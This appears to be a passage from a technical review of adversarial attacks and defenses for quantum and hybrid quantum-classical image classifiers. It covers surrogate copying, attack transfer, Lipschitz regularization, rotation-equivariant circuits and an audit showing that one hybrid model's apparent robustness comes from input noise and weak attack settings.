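The difficulty is the size of the grid. For four features and five gates per feature, it has $11^4$, or 14,641, points. For the 256 pixels of Wendlinger and colleagues, each loaded three times with equal weights, it would have $7^{256}$, or about $10^{216}$. Hernicht, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Scalability of Classical Surrogates for Real-World Quantum Machine Learning Applications*, estimated the largest circuit that different computers could copy this way:

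| Layers in the circuit | Laptop (16 GB of memory) | Workstation (8 TB) | Supercomputer (1.5 PB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–7 qubits | 13 qubits | 26 qubits |
| 2 | 4 qubits | 7 qubits | 13 qubits |
| 3 | 2–3 qubits | 5 qubits | 8–9 qubits |

The random Fourier features method reduces computation by sampling a small number of frequencies and fitting only their coefficients. Landman and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies it must sample grows linearly with the number of features and only logarithmically with the number of gates per feature. However, the bound includes a constant factor that scales as the inverse fourth power of the regularization strength, and they acknowledge that this factor can make the bound impractically large. Their proof also assumes that the circuit can produce any set of coefficients for its frequencies.

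*Potential and limitations of random Fourier features for dequantizing quantum machine learning* (Sweke, Recio-Armengol et al., 2023) studied more realistic circuits and found that the sampling method often has no guarantee of success. The number of frequencies grows exponentially with the number of features, so uniform sampling is very unlikely to find any particular one. To work efficiently, the method has to favor a fairly small set of frequencies, and they must be the ones that matter in the quantum model. An attacker who doesn't know which frequencies matter has no reliable way to choose them.

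In practice, a rough copy may be good enough. Hernicht and colleagues replaced the grid with the training data and sampled frequencies at random. On a laptop, they copied a nine-qubit, two-layer model that forecasts energy demand, using less than a billionth of its frequencies. The copy's mean squared error was 0.0224 on data scaled to between 0 and 1, or a typical error of about 0.15. They found that the resources needed grew linearly from four to eight qubits. But a copy fitted only to training data isn't guaranteed to be accurate between the data points, so Bernstein's inequality no longer ensures that its gradient is close to the original's.

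The copy also only has to be accurate within the perturbation budget around each input. In *Local surrogates for quantum machine learning*, Nair and Ferrie (2025) build copies for one region of the data, which takes fewer qubits, but they don't study attacks. According to *Learnable yet not simulable* (2026), a learned copy can use data that the quantum device has produced, whereas a conventional simulator predicts outputs from a description of the circuit. An attacker who knows an eight-qubit circuit and its trained parameters can simulate it, but one who lacks the parameters has to learn the function.

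Amplitude-encoded circuits are much easier to copy. For 256 pixels, the matrix $A_k$ has 32,896 distinct entries. If a target returned exact scores, an attacker could recover every entry by submitting images with one or two white pixels. One-pixel images give the diagonal entries and, with those known, each two-pixel image gives the entry that links its two pixels. The amplitude-encoded circuit of Wendlinger and colleagues resisted transfer from ordinary networks, but it would be fairly easy to copy exactly with this method. Copying their re-upload circuit on a full grid would be infeasible.

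### Four symbols and four models

Wendlinger and colleagues made a dataset in which the difference between classes is easy to see. It contains 16×16 images of the symbols −, +, ⊢ and ⊣, with 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The symbols vary in thickness and blur, and their orientation varies by up to 10 degrees. Adding a short bar to the left of ⊢ turns it into +, so a person can check whether an attack draws the missing bar or only adds noise.

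One quantum model is the re-upload circuit described earlier. The other, which uses amplitude encoding, has the same number of qubits and layers but only 768 trainable parameters, half as many. The first classical model is a small convolutional network with 1,024 parameters. The second is a "Fourier network", which computes the same kind of sum as a re-upload circuit but with only 32 frequency vectors. It learns both the frequencies and the coefficients from the labeled images, not from the trained quantum model, so an attacker could build one without querying the target.

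All four models reached at least 99% validation accuracy within ten passes through the training data, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the results. Such differences complicate the comparison by West and colleagues. White-box PGD sharply reduced every model's accuracy, though the convolutional network was relatively robust at a budget of 0.1.

For the transfer test, the researchers computed PGD perturbations with a budget of 0.1 for 100 images on each model and applied them to the others:

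| Source | Convolutional target | Fourier target | Re-upload target | Amplitude-encoded target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | white-box | transfers | transfers | little effect |
| Fourier | transfers | white-box | transfers, accuracy falls by 50 points | little effect |
| Re-upload | transfers | transfers, less than the reverse | white-box | little effect |
| Amplitude-encoded | little effect | little effect | little effect | white-box |

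With 100 images, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points. The study also has no random-noise control, so some of the 50-point drop could come from the re-upload model's general sensitivity. Even so, the table shows that quantum models as a group do not resist classical attacks, and that attacks built on them do not always transfer well to classical models.

The perturbations also differ from those of West and colleagues. When the attacks turned a ⊢ into a +, all four models' perturbations included the missing bar on the left. But the quantum models' perturbations were noisier than the classical models', and those from the amplitude-encoded model covered the whole image. West and colleagues had found clean, recognizable changes on an amplitude-encoded circuit, so neither noisy nor clean perturbations are a general property of quantum classifiers.

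The quadratic form of the score may explain the scattered perturbations. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, the entries of $A_k$ for that pixel never affect the training loss, so their values are a by-product of fitting the other pixels. The score's gradient at the black pixel depends on those entries, so an attack may change the pixel even though it contains no information about the class. Changing it would not affect a model that ignores this corner, which would help explain why attacks from the amplitude-encoded circuit failed on all the other models.

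### Limiting how fast the output can change

A Lipschitz bound is a number $L$ that limits how fast a model's output can change anywhere:

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

Berberich, Fink and colleagues (2023), in *Training robust and generalizable quantum models*, derived such a bound for circuits with trainable encodings. Gate $j$ applies the operation $e^{-i(w_j\cdot x+\theta_j)H_j}$, where $w_j$ contains the weights on the input, $\theta_j$ is an offset and $H_j$ determines the kind of rotation. Each gate adds at most $2\|M\|\|w_j\|\|H_j\|$ to the rate of change, so a circuit with $N$ gates satisfies

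$$L = 2\|M\|\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|w_j\|\,\|H_j\|$$

The offsets $\theta_j$ don't appear because they shift the rotation angle without changing how strongly it depends on the input. To lower the bound, Berberich and colleagues add a penalty on the weights to the training loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_k),y_k\big) + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|w_j\|^2\|H_j\|^2$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A very large value makes the model ignore its input, so perturbations cannot change its output, but it also cannot classify anything. In a small test, Berberich and colleagues trained a three-qubit circuit to decide whether a point lay inside a circle. Compared with the model trained without a penalty, the model with $\lambda = 0.5$ was less accurate on clean data but did better under large perturbations, while the model with $\lambda = 0.2$ did better at almost every noise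 level. They estimated the worst case by trying 200 random perturbations per point, which covers two dimensions fairly well but would miss most harmful directions in an image.

The penalty works only if the encoding weights are trainable. In a circuit with fixed encoding, the designer's choices determine the bound before training begins. Berberich, Fellner and Holm (2025), in *The interplay of robustness and generalization in quantum machine learning*, note that such circuits are often not very sensitive to altered data, but that training can't systematically make them more robust.

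Wendlinger and colleagues applied the penalty to their re-upload circuit and calculated the bound after 20 and 100 epochs:

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Bound after 20 epochs | Bound after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.11 | 106.33 |
| 0.1 | 18.18 | 19.77 |
| 0.2 | 13.50 | 11.83 |

After 20 epochs, a penalty of 0.2 lowered the bound from 73.11 to 13.50. The bounds for the Fourier and convolutional networks were 25.38 and 20.24, but comparing the bounds directly is misleading because the quantum outputs lie between −1 and 1, whereas the classical networks' scores have no fixed range. A classical network with widely separated scores can tolerate a larger change in each score without changing its prediction.

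In the re-upload circuit, each encoding gate receives one pixel, so changing every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ changes an output by at most $\varepsilon L$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this limit is 7.3 without the penalty and 1.35 with $\lambda = 0.2$. The first limit is uninformative because an output between −1 and 1 can never change by more than 2. The second is informative but too weak to guarantee that a prediction stays the same, because two outputs could each move 1.35 towards the other and close even the largest possible gap, which is 2.

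Amplitude encoding limits changes in the output more tightly, even without a regularization penalty. For an image with 40 white pixels on a black background, a perturbation budget of 0.1 can change an output by at most about 0.5. White-box PGD still sharply reduced the amplitude-encoded model's accuracy, which is possible if the outputs for different classes are close together. Wendlinger and colleagues expected amplitude-encoded circuits to have low Lipschitz bounds by design, but they didn't calculate one.

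### What regularization does to transfer

The penalty made the re-upload circuit harder to fool with attacks from the Fourier network. It also reduced the effect of training time on vulnerability to these attacks. Without the penalty, the model trained for 100 epochs was noticeably more vulnerable than the one trained for 20.

In the other direction, attacks computed on the re-upload circuit became better at fooling the Fourier network as $\lambda$ increased. Attacks from the model trained for 100 epochs were less successful. This matches what Demontis and colleagues found for strongly regularized classical models.

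Cleaner gradients probably explain part of the improvement. In attacks meant to turn a − into a +, the regularized circuit's perturbation showed a clearer vertical bar and less noise. If a pixel is always black in training, the data don't affect its weight, but the penalty pushes that weight from its initial value towards zero. The remaining gradient then depends more on pixels that both models use. For a defender, this partly offsets the benefit of the lower bound, because a less sensitive target may also be better aligned with the surrogate.

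The tutorial by Wendlinger and Tscharke presents adversarial training as another defense for the same circuit. They add 20 attacked images to 200 clean ones and train for two more epochs, after which the model correctly classifies three of the four attacked symbols shown. However, the training loop in their code selects only from the first 200 images, so the adversarial examples are never used, and the improvement must come from further training on clean images. The perturbations also come from the model before this training, so the test measures transfer from an older version of the model to a newer one. An attacker with access to the new version could compute new perturbations.

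### A circuit that ignores rotation

The amplitude-encoded circuit of Wendlinger and colleagues resisted every transferred attack in their study. Krumtünger and colleagues attacked a different amplitude-encoded circuit, and even attacks built on a linear surrogate often fooled it. Their circuit is rotationally equivariant, meaning that its layers treat an image and its rotated versions in the same way. Its measurement doesn't depend on orientation either, so the circuit gives all these versions the same scores.

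The encoding samples the image on rings around its center, with eight points per ring, and uses the samples $x_{r,a}$ as amplitudes. The index $r$ gives the ring and $a$ the position on it. Rotating the image by 45 degrees moves every sample one place around its ring. Let $R_g$ be the operation that moves the samples $g$ places. The trainable layers $U_\theta$ commute with $R_g$, so rotating before or after them has the same effect, and the measurement $M$ satisfies $R_g^\dagger M R_g = M$. For the encoded state, written as a density matrix $\rho = |\psi(x)\rangle\langle\psi(x)|$, the output is therefore the same before and after a rotation:

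$$f(R_g\rho R_g^\dagger) = \operatorname{Tr}\big[M U_\theta R_g\,\rho\,R_g^\dagger U_\theta^\dagger\big] = \operatorname{Tr}\big[R_g^\dagger M R_g\,U_\theta\,\rho\,U_\theta^\dagger\big] = f(\rho)$$

Since $f$ is linear in $\rho$, averaging this equation over all eight rotations gives

$$f(\rho) = f\big(\mathcal T(\rho)\big), \qquad \mathcal T(\rho) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{g=0}^{7} R_g\,\rho\,R_g^\dagger$$

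The circuit's output thus depends only on the group-averaged state $\mathcal T(\rho)$. Any change to the input that disappears in the average can't affect the prediction.

Averaging the states preserves more than averaging the rotated images would. The average image would contain only the mean brightness of each ring. A density matrix contains products of pairs of samples, and its average preserves the correlations

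$$C_{r,r'}(\Delta) = \sum_{a=0}^{7} x_{r,a}\,x_{r',a-\Delta}$$

for every pair of rings and every angular distance $\Delta$. To illustrate with only four points per ring, the patterns $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(1,0,1,0)$ have the same mean. Only the first has two neighboring bright points, so the circuit can distinguish them. It can't distinguish $(1,1,0,0)$ from $(0,1,1,0)$ if every other ring rotates by the same amount.

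A Fourier transform around each ring separates this information into eight parts, or symmetry sectors, numbered $m = 0$ to 7. The sector $m = 0$ contains the ring-averaged intensities, which are the mean brightness of each ring. The other sectors describe how brightness varies around the rings. In terms of the quadratic score, the symmetry splits the large matrix $A_k$ into eight blocks, so the circuit never combines samples from different sectors:

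$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{\|x\|^2}\sum_{m=0}^{7}\tilde x_m^\dagger\,B_{k,m}\,\tilde x_m$$

Here $\tilde x_m$ lists the Fourier coefficients for sector $m$, one per ring, and $B_{k,m}$ is the block for class $k$.

### What the circuit relies on

Krumtünger and colleagues trained the circuit on five tasks, each with 7,500 training and 500 test images. The first used microscope images of dopant atoms in silicon, made by rotating and adding noise to one original image per class. The others used MNIST digits, rotated digits, rotated Fashion-MNIST clothing, and CIFAR photographs of frogs and airplanes. They left out the digit 9 because a rotated 9 can look like a 6.

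They used three transformations to find out which information the circuit relied on. "Scrambling" changes all rings of an image with the same randomly chosen matrix, which makes the picture unrecognizable but preserves all the correlations. "Shuffling" rearranges the points on each ring independently, which preserves the ring averages but disrupts most of the correlations. "Mean removal" subtracts each ring's average brightness and keeps the variation around it. The results are average accuracies over five training runs:

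| Training images | Test images | Microscope | Digits | Rotated digits | Rotated clothing | Frog or airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 98% | 84% | 85% | 72% | 76% |
| clean | scrambled | 98% | 84% | 85% | 72% | 76% |
| clean | shuffled | 84% | 35% | 37% | 42% | 69% |
| clean | means removed | 82% | 55% | 50% | 43% | 72% |
| shuffled | clean | 93% | 59% | 59% | 56% | 70% |
| means removed | clean | 83% | 71% | 72% | 54% | 67% |

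Scrambling did not affect accuracy, as the theory predicts. For both digit tasks, the variation around the rings was more useful than the ring averages. Krumtünger and colleagues conclude that the circuit relied strongly on ring averages for the other three tasks.

The evidence is clearest for the microscope images. On images of clothing, shuffling and mean removal reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, and on images of frogs and airplanes, shuffling reduced it slightly more. Shuffling also preserves the sum of squared brightness on each ring, so the circuit's accuracy on shuffled images may not come from the averages alone.

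### Attacks through the ring averages

The researchers computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on four classical surrogates, with budgets up to 0.3. They trained a linear classifier and a small fully connected network on the ring samples, in the order used by the quantum circuit. The other two surrogates, a convolutional network and ResNet18, used the original images.

The linear and fully connected surrogates produced the stronger attacks on all five tasks. The quantum circuit was especially vulnerable on the microscope, clothing and CIFAR images, where it was about as fragile after training on clean images as after training on shuffled ones. Training on images without ring averages made it considerably more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 9 to 18 points. The paper plots accuracy under attack as curves, so these comparisons are more certain than exact figures read from the curves would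 be.

A linear surrogate can succeed because it can use some of the same information. A linear score that doesn't change under rotation must give every point on a ring the same weight, so it can depend only on the ring averages. The trained linear classifiers partly had this property. According to the similarity scores in the paper, weights that were constant around each ring made up about 71% of the squared weights for the microscope images, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. The share was about 64% for clothing and 52% for rotated digits.

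For the CIFAR frogs and airplanes, the share was only about 24%, the lowest of the five, although this was one of the tasks on which the circuit was most vulnerable. Shared use of ring averages may explain the microscope and clothing results, but it doesn't fully explain this result.

The attacks on ring samples are also somewhat artificial. The encoding takes 2,048 samples from each 1,024-pixel CIFAR image and 8,192 from each 4,096-pixel clothing image, so an attack that changes every sample separately can require combinations of values that no image would produce. The attacks made with ResNet18 and the convolutional network change actual pixels, which is closer to what an attacker could do, and they were weaker. Krumtünger and colleagues attribute the difference to the mismatch between the image and the ring representation.

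These results show that amplitude encoding doesn't by itself protect a classifier from classical surrogates. The attacker's choice of representation can matter more than the surrogate's complexity. A linear classifier on ring samples produced stronger attacks than ResNet18 did on the original images.

### Suppressing the fragile sector

The symmetry makes it easy to remove the ring averages from the circuit's decision. Krumtünger and colleagues changed the measurement from $Z_j$ to

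$$\widetilde M_j = Z_j \otimes \big(I - |0\rangle\langle 0|\big)$$

where $Z_j$ is the original measurement for class $j$ and $|0\rangle\langle 0|$ selects the sector $m = 0$. This deletes the first term from the sum of eight. Changing the ring averages can then alter the scores only through the common factor $1/\|x\|^2$, which doesn't affect which class has the highest score. The prediction is therefore completely immune to any perturbation that changes all points on a ring equally, whatever its size, as long as clipping doesn't make the changes unequal.

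For comparison, they also trained the original circuit on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples computed on the linear surrogate. The two defenses had different strengths:

| Surrogate | Attack on the original circuit | Adversarial training | Sector suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | strong | largest improvement | smaller improvement |
| Fully connected network | strong | large improvement | smaller improvement |
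| Convolutional network | weaker | little improvement | larger improvement |
| ResNet18 | weaker | little improvement | larger improvement |

Suppressing the sector improved robustness on all five tasks without a substantial loss of clean accuracy. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy more and worked best against attacks from the surrogate that generated its training examples. The adversarially trained circuit classified images attacked with this surrogate more accurately than clean ones, which suggests that it had adapted to that particular perturbation.

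The suppression must be in place during training to preserve clean accuracy. Removing the sector from an already trained circuit would give the same predictions as removing the ring averages from its test images, because the two scores differ only by a positive factor. On ordinary digits, this would reduce accuracy from 84% to 55%. A circuit trained with the new measurement can learn to make better use of the other seven sectors.

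Krumtünger and colleagues call the ring averages "brittle", but they tested only transferred attacks. The averages may be an easy target mainly because classical surrogates also learn to use them. An attacker with the circuit's own gradients could change the variation around the rings instead. The study did not test how well the suppression would protect against such an attack.

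## Attacks on hybrid models

The quantum classifiers described so far receive the image directly, at most resized or resampled. In a hybrid model, classical layers also process the input. The position of these layers determines how a perturbation is changed before it reaches the quantum circuit, and whether it has to pass through the circuit at all.

### Where the perturbation meets the circuit

In a quanvolutional network, a quantum circuit filters the image one small patch of pixels at a time, and a classical classifier receives the filtered image. The attacker's perturbation reaches the circuit unaltered, but each run of the circuit processes only the part of it that falls within one patch.

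In quantum transfer learning, the classical network comes first. It is pretrained on a large image dataset and reduces each image to a few numbers, and a small quantum circuit then helps classify the image from these numbers. The classical network can amplify or suppress an adversarial perturbation before it reaches the circuit, and a change to thousands of pixels may become a change to six rotation angles.

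A third design runs a quantum branch alongside a classical network and merges their predictions. The attacker can succeed by changing the classical prediction, the quantum one, or the weight the model gives to each. If the quantum branch has little influence on the result, the attacker can ignore it.

### Why a shared backbone should help the attacker

The classical layers that turn an image into features are called the backbone. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that web services have an incentive to adapt well-known pretrained networks, because these are free and perform well. An attacker may therefore be able to download the target's backbone.

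Suppose a hybrid target and a classical surrogate share the same frozen backbone and differ only in the layers after it, called the head. By the chain rule, the gradients of their losses are

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{target}} = J^{\mathsf T} v_{\text{target}}, \qquad \nabla_x L_{\text{surrogate}} = J^{\mathsf T} v_{\text{surrogate}}$$

The matrix $J$ describes how each backbone feature responds to each pixel, and $v$ describes how each model's loss responds to the features. Both models have the same $J$, so their gradients can differ only through $v$. With ResNet-18, $v$ has 512 entries, while a 768×512 color photograph has more than a million values. If both heads separate the classes using the same features, the two vectors $v$ should be similar and the attack should transfer, even if one head is quantum.

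This is still a hypothesis, because none of the hybrid studies below reports how well attacks transfer from a separately trained classical head to a quantum head on the same frozen backbone. Transferred attacks had little effect on the circuit in *A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection*, which has no classical backbone. That fits the hypothesis, but the circuit differs from these hybrids in its encoding and measurement too.

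Giving a surrogate an architecture similar to the target's does not ensure that attacks will transfer. *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao and Stamm, 2021) studied convolutional networks that detect image manipulation. Several common attacks failed to transfer between networks that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their class definitions. Networks trained separately for different classes can learn different features, whereas sharing a frozen backbone keeps the features identical. The result therefore casts more doubt on transfer between models with similar backbones than between models that share one.

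### A quantum filter in front of the classifier

*RobQuNNs* tested attack transfer in both directions between a quanvolutional network and a small convolutional network. The quantum filter divides a 28×28 MNIST digit into 196 patches of 2×2 pixels. Each pixel in a patch sets the rotation angle of one qubit, and measuring the four qubits gives four numbers. A fully connected layer turns the resulting 784 values into probabilities for the ten digits. The convolutional network has four ordinary filters instead of the quantum filter. In both models, the filters stay fixed and only the last layer is trained.

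The researchers compared five circuits. Four of them rotate each qubit about three axes and differ in which qubits they then entangle: none, neighboring pairs, the first qubit with each of the others, or every pair. The fifth has randomly chosen gates, one of which entangles qubits.

Under white-box FGSM, PGD and momentum attacks, the quanvolutional networks lost accuracy more slowly than the convolutional network. The paper reports an advantage of up to 60%, mostly at small perturbation budgets. The circuit that entangled every pair of qubits did best and the random circuit did worst, a difference the researchers attribute to entanglement.

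The circuit made little difference to transferred attacks. FGSM examples computed on the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of all five quantum versions by similar amounts. Examples computed on the quantum versions also substantially lowered the convolutional network's accuracy, though slightly less than in the other direction. The paper shows these results only as curves over a range of perturbation budgets, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. It also has no random-noise control.

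The researchers conclude that transferred attacks exploit weaknesses in the data or features and not in a particular circuit. The formulas for their circuits suggest a simpler explanation. The entangling gates come last and have the form $e^{-i\varphi Z_pZ_q}$, which changes only the phases of the amplitudes. The measurement of each qubit doesn't depend on those phases, so the gates have no effect on the result. The average output of qubit $k$ is

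$$\langle Z_k\rangle = \cos\beta_k\cos x_k - \sin\beta_k\cos\gamma_k\sin x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the angle that encodes the pixel, and $\beta_k$ and $\gamma_k$ are fixed rotation angles. Each output depends on a single pixel, and the four regular circuits compute exactly the same filter if they use the same angles.

With such a filter, the model is a linear classifier applied to pixels after each has passed through a fixed sinusoidal function. An attacker could build the same model on an ordinary computer. If the software follows the published formulas, entanglement can't explain why some of these four circuits did better under white-box attack, though different rotation angles or differences between training runs could. Given the formulas, it is also unsurprising that attacks generated on the convolutional network affected the four circuits similarly.

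### A quantum circuit behind a pretrained network

*Quantum Transfer Learning with Adversarial Robustness for Classification of High-Resolution Image Datasets* (Khatun and Usman, 2024) places a six-qubit circuit behind a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The backbone stays frozen, and a trainable layer compresses its 512 features into six rotation angles. The circuit then entangles and rotates the qubits in six layers. The classical model used for comparison has the same frozen backbone, followed by an ordinary trainable classification layer. A book chapter, *Adversarially Robust Quantum Transfer Learning* (Khatun and Usman, 2025), presents the same experiments.

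All the reported attacks are white-box. Khatun and Usman used FGSM with the gradient of the model under attack and didn't transfer any examples between the two models. The last column gives accuracy under attack after adversarial training:

| Images | Model | Clean | Attacked, ε = 0.1 | Attacked, ε = 0.3 | Adversarially trained, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants and bees | classical | 94.7% | 50.6% | 45.8% | 59.1% |
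| Ants and bees | hybrid | 96.1% | 53.9% | 47.5% | 67.8% |
| Road signs | classical | 93.7% | 85.4% | 83.3% | 92.4% |
| Road signs | hybrid | 95.8% | 89.6% | 87.5% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | classical | 92.1% | 50.1% | 50.2% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | hybrid | 95.8% | 50.9% | 50.0% | 86.2% |

Without adversarial training, the two models lost similar amounts of accuracy. On ants and bees, the hybrid led by 3.2 points at a budget of 0.1. That is about five of the 150 validation images, well within the margin of error. The hybrid's lead was larger after adversarial training, but the circuit may not be responsible for it. Khatun and Usman count 108 trainable parameters in the quantum circuit and 1,026 in the classical model, but the hybrid also has a compression layer with about 3,000, so it had more parameters to adapt.

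On CIFAR-10, the hybrid's accuracy stayed at 50% even with a budget of 1.0, which the chapter describes as relative robustness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker replace the picture with any other, so no classifier could withstand the best attack. The plateau therefore shows that a single FGSM step is a weak attack.

Khatun and Usman already have the two models needed to test the shared-backbone hypothesis. They could compute the perturbations on the classical model and apply them to the hybrid to measure how well the quantum head protects against an attacker who knows only the backbone.

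### Three explanations for apparent robustness

The most thorough study of a hybrid model under attack began as a proposal for a defense. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Quantum Circuits Bolster Artificial Intelligence Against Malicious Attacks* described QShield as a hybrid architecture that sharply increases the computation needed to generate attacks. The study now has a new title, and its version of December 2, 2026 uses the name QShield for a method of auditing hybrid models. The original architecture, now called QShield-Net, is the first model the researchers audit.

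They consider three explanations for a hybrid model's apparent robustness:

- Quantum processing: the circuit contributes something that a comparable classical component could not.
- Evaluation artifacts: the attacks are too weak, or the model's randomness confuses them.
- Classical side effects: another part of the design, such as noise added to the inputs, makes the model more robust.

QShield-Net adds slight random noise to each image and sends it through a ResNet-18 to get class scores. It also standardizes these scores, applies a random rotation that it redraws for every pass, and uses the result to set the angles of a four-qubit circuit with no trainable parameters. A small classical network then sets the weights of the classical and quantum predictions.

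### When a quantum circuit behaves like coin tosses

To test the first explanation, the audit checks whether a classical random process could produce the same measurement results as the circuit. One can if the circuit encodes each qubit separately and then applies only basis-preserving operations. These may rearrange bit strings, change phases or add certain kinds of noise, but they don't create new superpositions of bit strings.

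For example, take two qubits rotated by angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. When measured, each gives 0 with probability $(1+\cos\theta_i)/2$. A CNOT gate flips the second qubit if the first is 1. Tossing two coins with the same biases and turning over the second whenever the first shows 1 gives the same distribution of results, even though the gate can entangle the qubits.

In general, let $\boldsymbol\pi$ contain the probabilities of all the bit strings just after encoding. The final probabilities are

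$$\mathbf b = M_m\cdots M_1\,\boldsymbol\pi$$

where each $M_j$ is an ordinary table of transition probabilities that doesn't depend on the input. A Hadamard gate, which creates superpositions, breaks this equivalence. If it follows a rotation by $\theta$, the qubit gives 0 with probability $(1+\sin\theta)/2$, while the coin model would predict 1/2 for every angle.

QShield-Net's circuit satisfies the condition, as do the four regular circuits of *RobQuNNs*. Khatun and Usman's circuit doesn't, because it has trainable rotations after its entangling gates. Those rotations alone don't make it hard to copy, since its six qubits have only 64 amplitudes, which any computer can simulate.

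QShield-Net's second limitation is that its quantum output has practically the same distribution whatever the image shows, so a perturbation can't affect it. Standardizing the class scores gives the score vector almost the same length for every image, so only its direction carries information. The random rotation then makes every direction equally likely.

Because the rotation angles are small, the circuit usually returns four zeros, which count as a vote for class 0. During training, the network learned to rely on this constant vote to recognize class 0, although it carried no information about the image. In 10 of the 12 original hybrids, the backbone alone recognized at most 26% of the class-0 images, but the complete models recognized 72% to 100%.

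### From 94 wins to a few points

The researchers compared four versions of the hybrid QShield-Net with an ordinary ResNet-18, using eight attacks at mostly default settings. The data were MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and OrganAMNIST, a set of small CT images of 11 organs. The attacks succeeded less often against the hybrid in 94 of the 96 comparisons. The two exceptions involved a one-pixel attack that rarely worked on either kind of model.

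Some of the default attacks were poor tests. On MNIST, PGD started at a random point within the perturbation budget of 32/255 and took ten steps of 2/255. It could move a pixel by at most 20/255 from its starting value, often too little to reach the far edge of the budget. Square Attack, a query attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, but the hybrids' randomness interfered with this selection. Its success rate on MNIST was 52% against the classical network and between 6% and 10% against the hybrids.

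The researchers then designed 30 attacks for the hybrid. These included gradient attacks with 100 steps, some of which averaged the gradient over several random passes. Others targeted a particular wrong class, manipulated the weight given to the circuit, or used surrogates. For each image, the final score reflects whichever attack worked best. The figures below are robust accuracies, the share of all test images that a model still classifies correctly in this worst case:

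| Images | Perturbation budget | Classical network | Four hybrids | Hybrids' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32/255 | 3.0% | 4.3–6.9% | 2.7 points |
| OrganAMNIST | 8/255 | 24.4% | 25.2–33.2% | 3.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 15.8% | 20.3–24.6% | 7.2 points |

On MNIST, increasing the number of PGD steps from ten to 100 raised the success rate against the hybrids from 33–45% to 74–85%. Averaging gradients over ten passes added at most 2.6 points, so randomness did little to stop gradient attacks. The choice of loss mattered much more. An attack that maximizes the margin between class scores succeeded on 69% of the MNIST images against the classical network but only 17–45% against the hybrids. With the more common cross-entropy loss, the same kind of attack succeeded on 95% against the classical network and 84–88% against the hybrids. A test using only the margin-based attack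 would have greatly overstated the hybrids' robustness.

The extra time needed to generate attacks was also a poor defense. Simulating the circuit made most attacks 18 to 250 times slower than on the classical network. But an attacker can replace the circuit with the coin-toss formula, which gives the same output, and computing a gradient then takes only 1.4 to 2.0 times as long as on the classical network.

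### What the surrogates found

The audit used three kinds of surrogate: the separately trained classical network, the hybrid's own backbone without the quantum branch, and a copy of the hybrid with its random rotation fixed and its input noise switched off. The last two help a white-box attacker get around the randomness, but they use the target's own weights, so an outsider couldn't build them.

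The benefit is clearest with Square Attack. With up to 5,000 queries per image, it fooled the complete hybrids on only 2–13% of the attacked images and the copies without randomness on 41–72%. When the researchers applied the perturbations that fooled the copies to the complete hybrids, they worked on 19–42%, so the hybrids had disrupted the search for a perturbation more than they had resisted the perturbation itself.

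Adding all the transferred attacks to the other main attacks lowered the hybrids' robust accuracy by a further 3.5 to 9.9 points on MNIST, at most 7.2 points on OrganAMNIST and at most 0.8 on CIFAR-10. These figures partly reflect the order in which the researchers added the attacks, because in this sequence they ran one of the strongest targeted attacks only on a surrogate. Beyond all the attacks they ran directly on the complete hybrids, including that targeted attack, the transferred attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most about 2.5 further points.

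These results support part of the shared-backbone hypothesis, since attacks can carry over from a hybrid's classical parts to the whole model. The classical network provides a more realistic test. It started from the same ImageNet weights as the hybrid's backbone, but training then updated every layer of both models. The paper combines the attacks transferred from this network with those from the other surrogates, so the results don't show how well an outsider could attack the hybrid with only this network.

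### A classical network with the same noise

The hybrids kept a small advantage even under the strongest attacks. To find its source, the researchers retrained QShield-Net and an ordinary network five times each. They also trained a classical network with the same Gaussian input noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.01. The table gives average differences in robust accuracy, with 95% intervals in the most important row:

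| Comparison, in percentage points | MNIST | OrganAMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QShield-Net minus ordinary network | +3.3 | +4.2 | +5.2 |
| Network with noise minus ordinary network | +1.2 | +2.9 | +4.6 |
| QShield-Net minus network with noise | +2.1 (−1.0 to 5.7) | +1.2 (−1.8 to 4.3) | +0.5 (−1.8 to 2.9) |
| QShield-Net without noise minus ordinary network | +0.2 | +2.6 | +1.1 |

The evidence that noise explains the hybrid's advantage is strongest on CIFAR-10. Adding only the noise to the classical network reproduced nearly the whole advantage, and removing it from the hybrid eliminated most of the gain. The noise is also larger relative to the attack on this dataset, with a standard deviation of 2.55/255 against a perturbation budget of 2/255.

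The evidence is weaker for the other two datasets, where the hybrid and the noise-trained network are statistically indistinguishable but the intervals are wide enough to allow a difference of several points. The mathematical argument is more decisive. The circuit's output contains no information about the image, and a classical random process can reproduce it exactly. Even a real benefit from the branch therefore wouldn't require quantum processing.

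Changing the circuit's entangling pattern or noise had no consistent effect across datasets, and neither did replacing the random quantum output with its average.

Adversarial training had a far larger effect than any of these changes. An adversarially trained classical network had similar clean accuracy to QShield-Net, but its robust accuracy was 38 to 87 points higher. Under the larger perturbation budgets commonly used for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of both QShield-Net and the noise-trained network fell to essentially zero.

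### A quantum head that training ignored

The second model in the audit avoids both weaknesses of QShield-Net's circuit. It adds a six-qubit re-upload circuit to a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Trainable rotations follow the entangling gates, so the coin-toss theorem doesn't apply, and the circuit receives information from the image through a learned set of angles. The class scores are

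$$\mathbf y = W_c\mathbf h + \gamma W_q\mathbf q$$

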